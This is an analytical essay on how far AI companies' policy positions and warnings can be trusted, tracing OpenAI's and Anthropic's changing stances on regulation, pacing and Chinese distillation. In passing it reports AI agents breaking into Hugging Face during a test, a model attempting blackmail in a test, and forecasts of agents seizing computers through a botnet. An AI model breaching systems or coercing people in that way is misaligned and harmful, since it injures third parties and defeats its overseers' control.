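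OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By July 29, Altman was backing legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 requiring developers to notify any organization whose security their models had breached without permission.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2026), then called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

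Lehane asked for testing, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He did not repeat Altman's 2023 request for licenses or ask for a government power to refuse a release. OpenAI now accepts compulsory rules, but it hasn't restored the part of its 2023 proposal that would have given an agency the most control over its products.

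### Anthropic drops mandatory tests, then returns to them

Anthropic's chief executive gave the Senate a stricter proposal than Altman's. Amodei (2023) compared AI models to cars and airplanes in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He recommended that Congress require all new models to pass safety tests before release, with further checks during training. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially and that a slowdown might be necessary.

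A year later, California was considering SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have created a new state agency and let the state sue a developer over a poor safety plan before anyone was harmed. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted companies to decide what went into their plans and the state to act only after a disaster, with a few exceptions, such as lying about a plan or an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic cited Amodei's Senate testimony in the letter as evidence of the danger but did not mention the tests he had recommended.

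Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. This experience was new, and it was a good reason for flexible rules. But Amodei had already told the Senate that the science of testing was in its infancy, and he had still wanted mandatory tests.

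Amodei had wanted a federal agency, NIST, to oversee the tests, so one could also argue that Anthropic was consistent in opposing a state agency. But that explains only part of the letter, because Anthropic also objected to enforcement before harm occurred.

Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain of this. The bill never became law. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which relies on disclosure, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

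Anthropic kept talking about danger when Congress became more interested in competition with China. Its co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee in June 2025 that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough without safety (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a member asking Clark about a test in which Anthropic's own model had attempted blackmail.

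Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed much stronger rules. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airplane. The plan returns to what Amodei proposed in 2023, and he describes it as a step beyond transparency, which he says was the right policy while the risks were unclear.

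### Which explanation fits the timing?

The table sets out what had changed by the time each company took its new position.

| Change of position | Evidence | Market position | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: from licenses to opposing prior approval | More capable models; delayed launches in Europe | ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users; plans to spend $500 billion on infrastructure and to end the cap on investors' profits | Senators of both parties were open to licenses in 2023; Cruz was hostile to them in 2025 |
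| OpenAI, June to September 2026: toward mandatory rules | Its agents broke into Hugging Face; agents could do research tasks that take people days | Preparing to sell shares to the public | White House deadline for a safety framework; bills in Congress and the states |
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024: from mandatory tests to plans that companies write | Trouble applying its own safety policy | More products on sale, and so more to lose from delays | A specific bill, with penalties, was moving through a legislature |
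| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: from disclosure to binding tests | Its Mythos model's hacking ability | Far higher valuation; preparing to sell shares to the public | A new executive order; more policymakers willing to act |

Politics best predicts when OpenAI changed its position. In May 2023, Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called Altman's support for regulation a "smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation may as well welcome it and help shape it. If so, OpenAI's enthusiasm should have faded when the threat of regulation did and returned when the threat returned, and it did. New evidence could also explain the change in the summer of 2026, which came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, but not the one in 2025, when the models had become more powerful and Altman wanted fewer controls on them.

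Market position better predicts which rules OpenAI supports. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that a well-funded frontier lab already does everything on OpenAI's September list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This is the raising-rivals'-costs argument. But Lehane, like Altman in 2023, wants to exempt startups and small developers, so the main burden would fall on companies close enough to the frontier to threaten OpenAI but without its resources.

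The Next Web also notes that OpenAI had said nothing about a Florida proposal for criminal sanctions. One would expect a self-interested company to keep quiet, but the proposal was only days old, so the silence isn't strong evidence of self-interest.

OpenAI's request to California fits a self-interested explanation less well. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for a duty to report the kind of break-in it had just committed. The request may still have helped repair OpenAI's reputation, and an expert told Fortune that preventing harm might be only part of the company's intention.

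Anthropic's position changed in 2024, when legislators proposed a strict rule. Amodei had risked little by recommending mandatory tests to the Senate, because no bill contained them, but SB 1047 would have exposed the company to lawsuits. Anthropic's alternative was not entirely self-serving, since it would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans were inadequate, even when someone else had misused the model. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability can't fully replace prevention.

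Anthropic kept supporting state laws in 2025 despite the mood in Washington, so politics does not explain its position. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* describes officials' annoyance at the company's calls for caution. In the same article, Kirsten Martin, a dean at Carnegie Mellon University, says that when one big company accepts regulation, the others "look selfish". Anthropic therefore also stood to gain, at least among customers and employees who wanted a responsible company.

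There is unusually good evidence that Anthropic's change in 2026 reflected honest learning, because the company had predicted it. Anthropic wrote in its letter to Newsom that prescriptive rules like those in aerospace might make sense in as little as two to three years, and Amodei proposed such rules 22 months later. A prediction is better evidence than a later explanation because nobody could have fitted it to the events.

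Amodei's reasoning in 2026 did not exactly match the prediction, though. Anthropic had said that prescriptive rules would make sense once the industry had established which safety practices worked, but his main reason was that the risks had become clear, especially in cybersecurity. His risk forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2023 he told the Senate there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing steps for a biological attack. In June 2026 he still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity.

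Commercial interest could also explain the 2026 proposal. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion, the figure Chhabra (2025) cited in Senate testimony for the company in December 2025, to nearly $1 trillion by late 2026. Anthropic was already restricting access to Mythos, so a rule that let the government hold back dangerous models would have forced its rivals to make a similar sacrifice. However, the proposal would also have given a veto over Anthropic's products to an administration that had been openly irritated with the company. Amodei asked for safeguards against political favoritism, but a company concerned only with sales might still not have taken the risk.

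In June 2026, Amodei called for a government power to block releases, while Altman lobbied against one. Both had seen the evidence about Mythos, faced the same Congress and ran companies that were growing extremely fast. According to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public by September. Since the two men disagreed, neither the evidence nor the politics of the day can have determined what a frontier company would say. They may have had different beliefs, or different things to gain from the same rule.

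### Public and private positions

The best-known charge of hypocrisy against an AI company concerns the European Union's AI Act. In June 2023, a month after Altman's first Senate hearing, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the law while Altman publicly called for regulation. In a September 2022 paper to those officials, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

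The two positions are easier to reconcile than the report suggested. Altman also told the Senate that existing models did not need licenses. In both places, OpenAI wanted to keep the strictest rules away from the products it was selling. It emphasized the rules it would accept for future systems when speaking to senators, and the rules it wanted to avoid for current systems when speaking to European officials. A listener in either place could have misunderstood what OpenAI wanted without hearing a false statement.

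Anthropic's public and less visible positions differed in a similar way. Amodei told the Senate he hoped for a "race to the top" on safety. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked California to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents, to protect fewer whistleblowers and to remove the word "perjury" from the bill. Each request had a rationale. For example, the company thought a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an incident. In 2026 Amodei wrote that companies should have to report serious incidents "promptly", which could mean either deadline.

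This letter became public, so critics could compare it with Amodei's testimony. As with lobbying reports, a company that puts more in writing gives critics more to use against it, so the known gaps between public and private positions are probably a poor guide to how many exist.

Written answers after a hearing can also reveal what a witness would rather not say. In 2025 Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary safety commitments it had made under President Biden. OpenAI replied that it "continues to prioritize" safe and transparent development, which didn't answer the question. Asked about similar commitments from a summit in Seoul, it said plainly that it remained committed to them. Schatz had good reason to ask again, because the difference between the two answers left open whether OpenAI had abandoned the earlier commitments. It may only have been reluctant to defend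 them under a new administration that had rejected much of Biden's AI policy.

### What does inconsistency prove?

A reversal is weak evidence of bad faith when the facts are changing quickly. Suppose a committee thinks a company is equally likely to follow the evidence or its own interests. Over three years, a company that follows the evidence might have a 50% chance of changing its position, and one that follows its interests a 75% chance. If the company changes its position, the committee should raise its estimate that the company follows its interests from 50% to only 60%.

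The direction and timing of a change are more informative. The two clearest cases of positions changing with interests are OpenAI's change by 2025 and Anthropic's in 2024. Both changes favored looser rules and suited the company's interests at the time, and neither resulted from a discovery that AI was less dangerous than the company's chief executive had told the Senate. The changes in 2026 favored stricter rules and followed real events, though both companies also had commercial reasons to make them.

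Even clear evidence that a company changed its position out of self-interest does not show which position was right. Senators who find that Altman reversed his position on licenses must still decide whether licenses would work.

Consistent testimony doesn't prove honesty either. Anthropic has hardly changed its position on keeping advanced chips from adversaries. Amodei's first recommendation in 2023 was to secure the supply chain, and in 2025 access to chips was the point Chhabra most wanted senators to remember. Anthropic may have been right about chips all along, but it has also had Chinese competitors the whole time, so it has had no commercial reason to change its testimony.

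## Should a company be believed when it says its own AI is dangerous?

On September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This looks like a statement against interest, since Anthropic earns its money by improving models, but several critics thought it served the company's interests very well.

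### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for alarm. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

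Outsiders have confirmed part of this. The attack hit another company, and METR investigated it. METR also found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But much of the essay's urgency comes from the botnet, which is only a forecast.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made that difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly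 reduce the risk, because researchers can learn much more about safety from current models than they could from 2023 models.

Altman, Elon Musk and Google's Demis Hassabis all expressed sympathy with the essay, according to *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"* (정, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an earlier open letter on pacing, which had 1,224 signatures from employees of frontier companies. This support is weaker evidence than it looks. If a slowdown suits every leading company, their chief executives share a bias, and so do the many employees who own shares.

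President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

On November 30, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wrote that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both of these passages and agrees with them.

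### What did the warning cost Anthropic?

By then Anthropic had taken several steps without waiting for a law or for its rivals. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which delayed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety work and was moving over 100 more.

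Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but a short one. It will not use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days. The Straits Times points out that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November. A company that was running late for ordinary reasons could call the delay a safety measure and give up nothing. A committee should ask to see the original schedule, which could settle this.

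Investors didn't seem to see the delay as a great sacrifice. Anthropic went public on November 19, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its shares sold for $83 in the offering and briefly fell below that price the following week. On the morning of Amodei's announcement, they were up about 8%, at $98.85, though other news could have moved the price.

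The warning also created legal and political problems for the companies. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, so they would have had less to quote if the companies had kept quiet about slowing down.

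Anthropic also gains from being seen as careful. Amodei writes in the November essay that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond the same way. A slowdown may also cost the company little in sales. According to 정, Amodei told an audience in September that people were using only 5% to 10% of AI's potential value, so the market could keep growing. Nobody outside the company has the figures to weigh these gains against the costs.

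### Three suspicious explanations

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three cynical explanations for AI companies' warnings about their own technology and rejects all of them. The explanations are worth testing separately because they predict different behavior.

| Explanation | How the warning would pay | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | If AI could kill everyone, it must be good enough for office work | Warnings that stress power and not failures, timed to help sales; no limits on the product |
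| Distraction | Talk of extinction leaves less room for complaints about plagiarism or water use | Silence about present harms; less scrutiny from lawmakers |
| Shutting out rivals | Strict rules leave the market to a few large companies | Rules that cost rivals more; protection from lawsuits and state laws; no sacrifice until the rules bind everyone |

Amodei's warnings make poor advertising, although the timing fits, since he published his first essay about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public. A company can't earn money from a model it is holding back, and businesses considering AI agents are unlikely to be attracted by stories of disobedient ones. It would be easier to boast about the same progress without asking anyone to restrict it. The day before Amodei's second essay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, which Amodei called dangerous,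 for a leap in its Gemini model.

Distraction is the weakest of the three. Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks and economic disruption, and his June proposals included wage insurance for people who lose work to AI, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). Lawmakers also gave AI companies more attention after his first essay. Within days, House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a briefing with experts. However, talk of catastrophe can crowd out other complaints even if nobody intends it to, so people who worry about plagiarism may be right that the warnings have this effect.

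The third explanation is more plausible, because a slowdown could protect the leaders. Suppose two companies each plan to spend an extra $10 billion on training just to keep up with each other. Neither gains ground if both spend it, so by agreeing not to, each saves $10 billion and keeps its place. In the September essay, Amodei himself described a benefit of coordinated pacing as giving developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

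A company might seek a rule that binds all AI developers out of greed, but a truly frightened company would want one too. If it slowed down alone, it would lose its lead while its rivals built the dangerous systems anyway. Asking for such a rule is therefore weak evidence of either fear or greed. The terms of the rule are better evidence, and critics have rightly concentrated on them.

### David Sacks and the charge of capture

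David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March 2026, replied to Amodei and Altman that they should slow down if they wanted to and ask for nothing in return. According to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory ..."

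Half of Sacks's test of the companies' sincerity is good. A company seeking regulatory capture would make no sacrifices until a rule bound its rivals. If Amodei's account of the November measures is accurate, Anthropic has made some sacrifices without such a rule.

The other half of the test is unfair, because it treats any request for a law as proof of bad faith. A company that slows down can't make others slow down too. Sacks would rely on product liability to discipline the industry, but liability can't cover the largest catastrophes.

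In his November essay, Amodei answers Sacks directly on liability. He argues against immunity from lawsuits and against ending stricter state laws, both of which a company seeking protection would probably have asked Congress for. He may have done so because Sacks and others had criticized him, but the law he is asking for would protect Anthropic less than critics had feared.

Sacks had a more specific objection in October, when he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." A fixed threshold does catch more companies as computing gets cheaper, and startups would find the paperwork harder to afford than Anthropic would.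 This is a good argument for raising the threshold over time. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so Congress could offer Anthropic a bill with that limit. If Anthropic then fought to keep startups under the rules, the charge of regulatory capture would be much stronger.

Sacks also told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He is a venture capitalist by profession, and investors in startups tend to gain from light rules. Anyone can check which companies the bill would cover, so his point about the threshold doesn't depend on his motives. His opinion that people are panicking is harder to check and deserves the same skepticism as a chief executive's.

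### Jensen Huang and the sellers of chips

Three days after Amodei's first essay, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said on the same conference stage as Amodei, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). That week he said in an interview that companies should push ahead "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). He also called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

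Huang has at least as large a commercial stake as Amodei. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, and a slowdown in training would probably mean fewer orders, so his opposition is weak evidence that AI is safe.

Huang also put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He presumably meant that the risk was negligible, because under Bayes' rule no evidence could ever raise a probability of exactly zero. A few weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one leaves the decision to companies that, by Huang's own account, might be out of control.

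Huang's argument is more useful than his estimate. According to 정, Huang said that safety was an engineering problem, that it didn't require companies to go slower, and that a company could simply decline to release a product it had not shown to be safe. Withholding unproven products would deal with many dangers to customers. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were still taking a test and had not been released to the public. It also wouldn't address self-improvement, which happens inside companies before any release.

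Huang's reaction also counts a little against the advertising explanation. If frightening people were a good way to sell AI, Huang would have a reason to join in, since his company sells the most AI chips. Instead, he pressed Amodei about the warnings at the White House, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). But he may only have feared regulation more than he valued the publicity.

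Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also does not want to join what *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) calls an "AI OPEC", after the cartel of oil exporters. A company that is trying to catch up has good reason to oppose a limit on how fast AI is developed, even one that makes everyone safer.

### Would they say it without the money?

Alexander's first argument against the cynics is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented work at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing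 Award with him, turned to activism the same year.

The 2024 survey is good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the worry. It does less to support Amodei's particular claims, because it can't show that self-improvement sped up in 2026 or that a botnet is a year away. The figures Alexander gives also don't compare academics with company researchers, so they don't show that the two groups are equally concerned. And many academics take money from the industry, as earlier research on computer science faculty found, so "unaffiliated" is a matter of degree.

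Alexander also lists people who left AI companies over the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. These departures are hard to explain as advertising or regulatory capture, since people who leave no longer profit much from either. Their willingness to give up money is evidence that they believed the danger was real. But the list can't show how common that belief is, because employees who think the danger is small have no reason to resign in public, and hardly anyone hears about them.

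Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which is a reason to discount his opinion somewhat. But Amodei's company is worth hundreds of times as much, so a reader who dismisses LeCun for that reason can't accept Amodei's opinion on trust.

Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That year, as an OpenAI employee, he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that might eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, didn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors.

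The early record makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell shares in 2026. He also wanted AI developers to cooperate, which is part of the remedy, years before he had a lead to protect. Brockman's reaction also suggests the fear wasn't a sales tactic, because he looked for a commercial advantage in the idea and apparently couldn't find one.

However, the record proves that the fear is sincere, not that it is accurate, since a person can hold a mistaken belief for thirteen years. Someone who believes that AI will soon be extremely powerful has a reason both to fear it and to start an AI company, so it isn't surprising that the same people do both.

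Third, Alexander argues that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb." He is probably right about a plot that depended on Congress in September 2026, when the president was leading the opposition to new rules and lawmakers of both parties doubted that they could pass any. A licensing agency could also have turned its powers on Anthropic. But regulatory capture isn't generally a foolish strategy. Airlines and DuPont benefited from rules on their own businesses, and a company can see that a rule would benefit it without having a secret plan.

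### A sincere person can propose a convenient rule

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says but still thinks someone else should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that Anthropic is winning the race, that all of its proposals benefit Anthropic, and that it will revise them if they get in its way. He compares the embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron, because the government would not be forcing Anthropic to accept them. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants the government to regulate AI, but without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the regulation.

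Karpf doesn't dispute the danger, and he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes it worse. His argument is about who should have authority. Evidence that Amodei is honest can't rebut that argument, so Alexander's essay and Karpf's could both be right.

Karpf overstates his case in places. He writes that Amodei believes the public should trust the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei had asked in June for the government to have the power to block releases, and in his September essay he called on governments to require other companies to accept embedded evaluators. Karpf also says that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Delaying the sale would not by itself have made any model safer, although new shareholders may well push Anthropic to move faster.

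Karpf's prediction about revisions has held up better. Two months after he made it, Anthropic adopted a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommended. A frightened company might also refuse to wait 60 days if its rivals were not waiting. But if competition justifies a shorter wait now, it could justify dropping the wait later, and only a law would prevent that.

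Sincere people can also choose a convenient remedy without noticing, much as the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment slanted their scores. Amodei has far more at stake than they did, since one of the remedies he is considering would close his company. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe careful management can reduce the risk to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to make it safer.

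There is therefore probably a limit to how severe a company's warnings can be. A company can say that its technology is dangerous enough to need rules, but it can hardly say that nobody should build it and then carry on building it. Committees that hear only from companies will not hear warnings that call the companies' own existence into question. If the danger is greater than a company can admit while staying in business, even an alarmed company is understating it.

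Some of Amodei's ideas also have support from people who don't share his stake. *Coordinated pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, proposes a similar scheme in which developers would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. This trigger is more specific than Amodei's general limit on the rate of progress, so outsiders can more easily see whether a company is keeping its word. A committee that favors pacing can start from a proposal like this one and let Anthropic comment on it.

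### Two models too dangerous to release

Amodei worked at OpenAI when it gave an earlier warning of this kind. In February 2019, the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose. OpenAI declined to release the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Amodei co-wrote the paper on the model, and Alexander writes that in those years he constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release.

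OpenAI released increasingly large versions over the next nine months and the full model that November. By then two graduate students from Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 scored by the next largest version, which was already public.

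GPT-2 is a rare case in which a company's warning about its own model could be tested. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 because it feared misuse. It called the decision a precaution and an experiment, and did not claim to be certain of the danger. After November 2019 anyone could use the full model, and no disaster followed, so the warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm, though people did later misuse more powerful models in the ways OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time of the warning, so it gave up hardly any revenue by withholding the model. It also got a great deal of press coverage, along with accusations of hype from other researchers.

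One false alarm should lower trust in the next warning, but not destroy it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20% of models are dangerous and a developer admits a real danger 70% of the time. Suppose also that a committee thinks the developer is as likely to raise false alarms about 5% of safe models as about 35%. A warning would then raise the committee's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 47%. If the committee already knows of one false alarm, it should lean toward the higher rate, and a new warning would raise its estimate only to 36%. Safe models released without a warning should restore trust, and about five of them would offset the false alarm. Critics who cite GPT-2 should therefore also count the models that its makers released without a warning.

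Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to selected customers in the spring of 2026, gives policymakers more reason to believe the company than OpenAI's 2019 warning did. OpenAI warned about how society would react to fake text, which nobody could test without releasing the model. Anthropic warned that its model could break into computer systems. If the model finds a flaw in a program, the people who maintain the program can run the attack and see whether it works, so they can verify this part of the claim. Anthropic also had a business at stake by 2026, and it lost revenue with every customer it turned away.

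The sacrifice was only partial, because the selected customers could use the model and the restriction made access to it more valuable. Anthropic's broader claim, that a general release would help attackers more than defenders, is much harder to confirm than the flaws. The full release of GPT-2 showed whether OpenAI had been right, but a company that keeps its model restricted never faces that test. The customers with access are not ideal judges either, because they had an advantage over everyone still waiting. A committee could ask Anthropic how many of the flaws the maintainers had confirmed and how serious they were. It could also ask whether older models that anyone could buy were able to find the same flaws, in which case restricting Mythos protected very little.

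## Should a company be believed when it says a rival is a security threat?

A company's claim that a rival is dangerous should hardly change anyone's mind without supporting evidence. The company gains if lawmakers respond by cutting the rival off from customers, chips or data, and it risks much less than it would by calling its own model dangerous, which may reduce its sales.

A company's claim that a rival is a security threat is hard to check. Most of the evidence is in the accuser's own records, and the company has a good reason to keep them private, because a full account of how it caught someone would teach others how to avoid getting caught. Intelligence agencies keep their evidence secret too. The accused are often foreign companies that will not testify, so a committee can't count on them to produce documents that help their side, as it can in other disputes. A committee member who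 takes their side may also look disloyal.

### The accusations about distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies that trained models on the outputs of American ones without permission.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee on competition with China a memo about DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defenses.

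Anthropic made a more detailed accusation eleven days later. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic traced the traffic through IP addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

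On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is less than directing them, and that the agencies called even awareness only likely.

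A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been less dismissive in July, when they told American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments.

The fullest Chinese reply, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), accuses the Americans of double standards. It cites Stanford researchers, who trained their Alpaca model on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Both examples are fair, though American hypocrisy wouldn't make the distillation accusation false. The essay also cites the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, which built a model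 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weaker because Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so the company didn't need fake accounts to access it.

### Did it happen?

Some distillation certainly happened. The best public evidence comes from Chinese researchers, who had no reason to help OpenAI make its case. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and assembling 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way.

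Distillation is not illegal, and developers all over the world do it. Anthropic also alleges the use of networks of fake accounts, which is not ordinary practice. The papers don't show that anyone ran such networks, though, so the public mostly has to trust the American companies' logs on that point.

The September advisory is weaker support than one might expect from three agencies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cited the industry's own disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They also described MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which Anthropic had reported in February. Where the agencies repeated what a company had told them, the advisory isn't independent evidence. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, since they covered more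 companies and newer models than Anthropic had, but outsiders can't tell which findings came from it.

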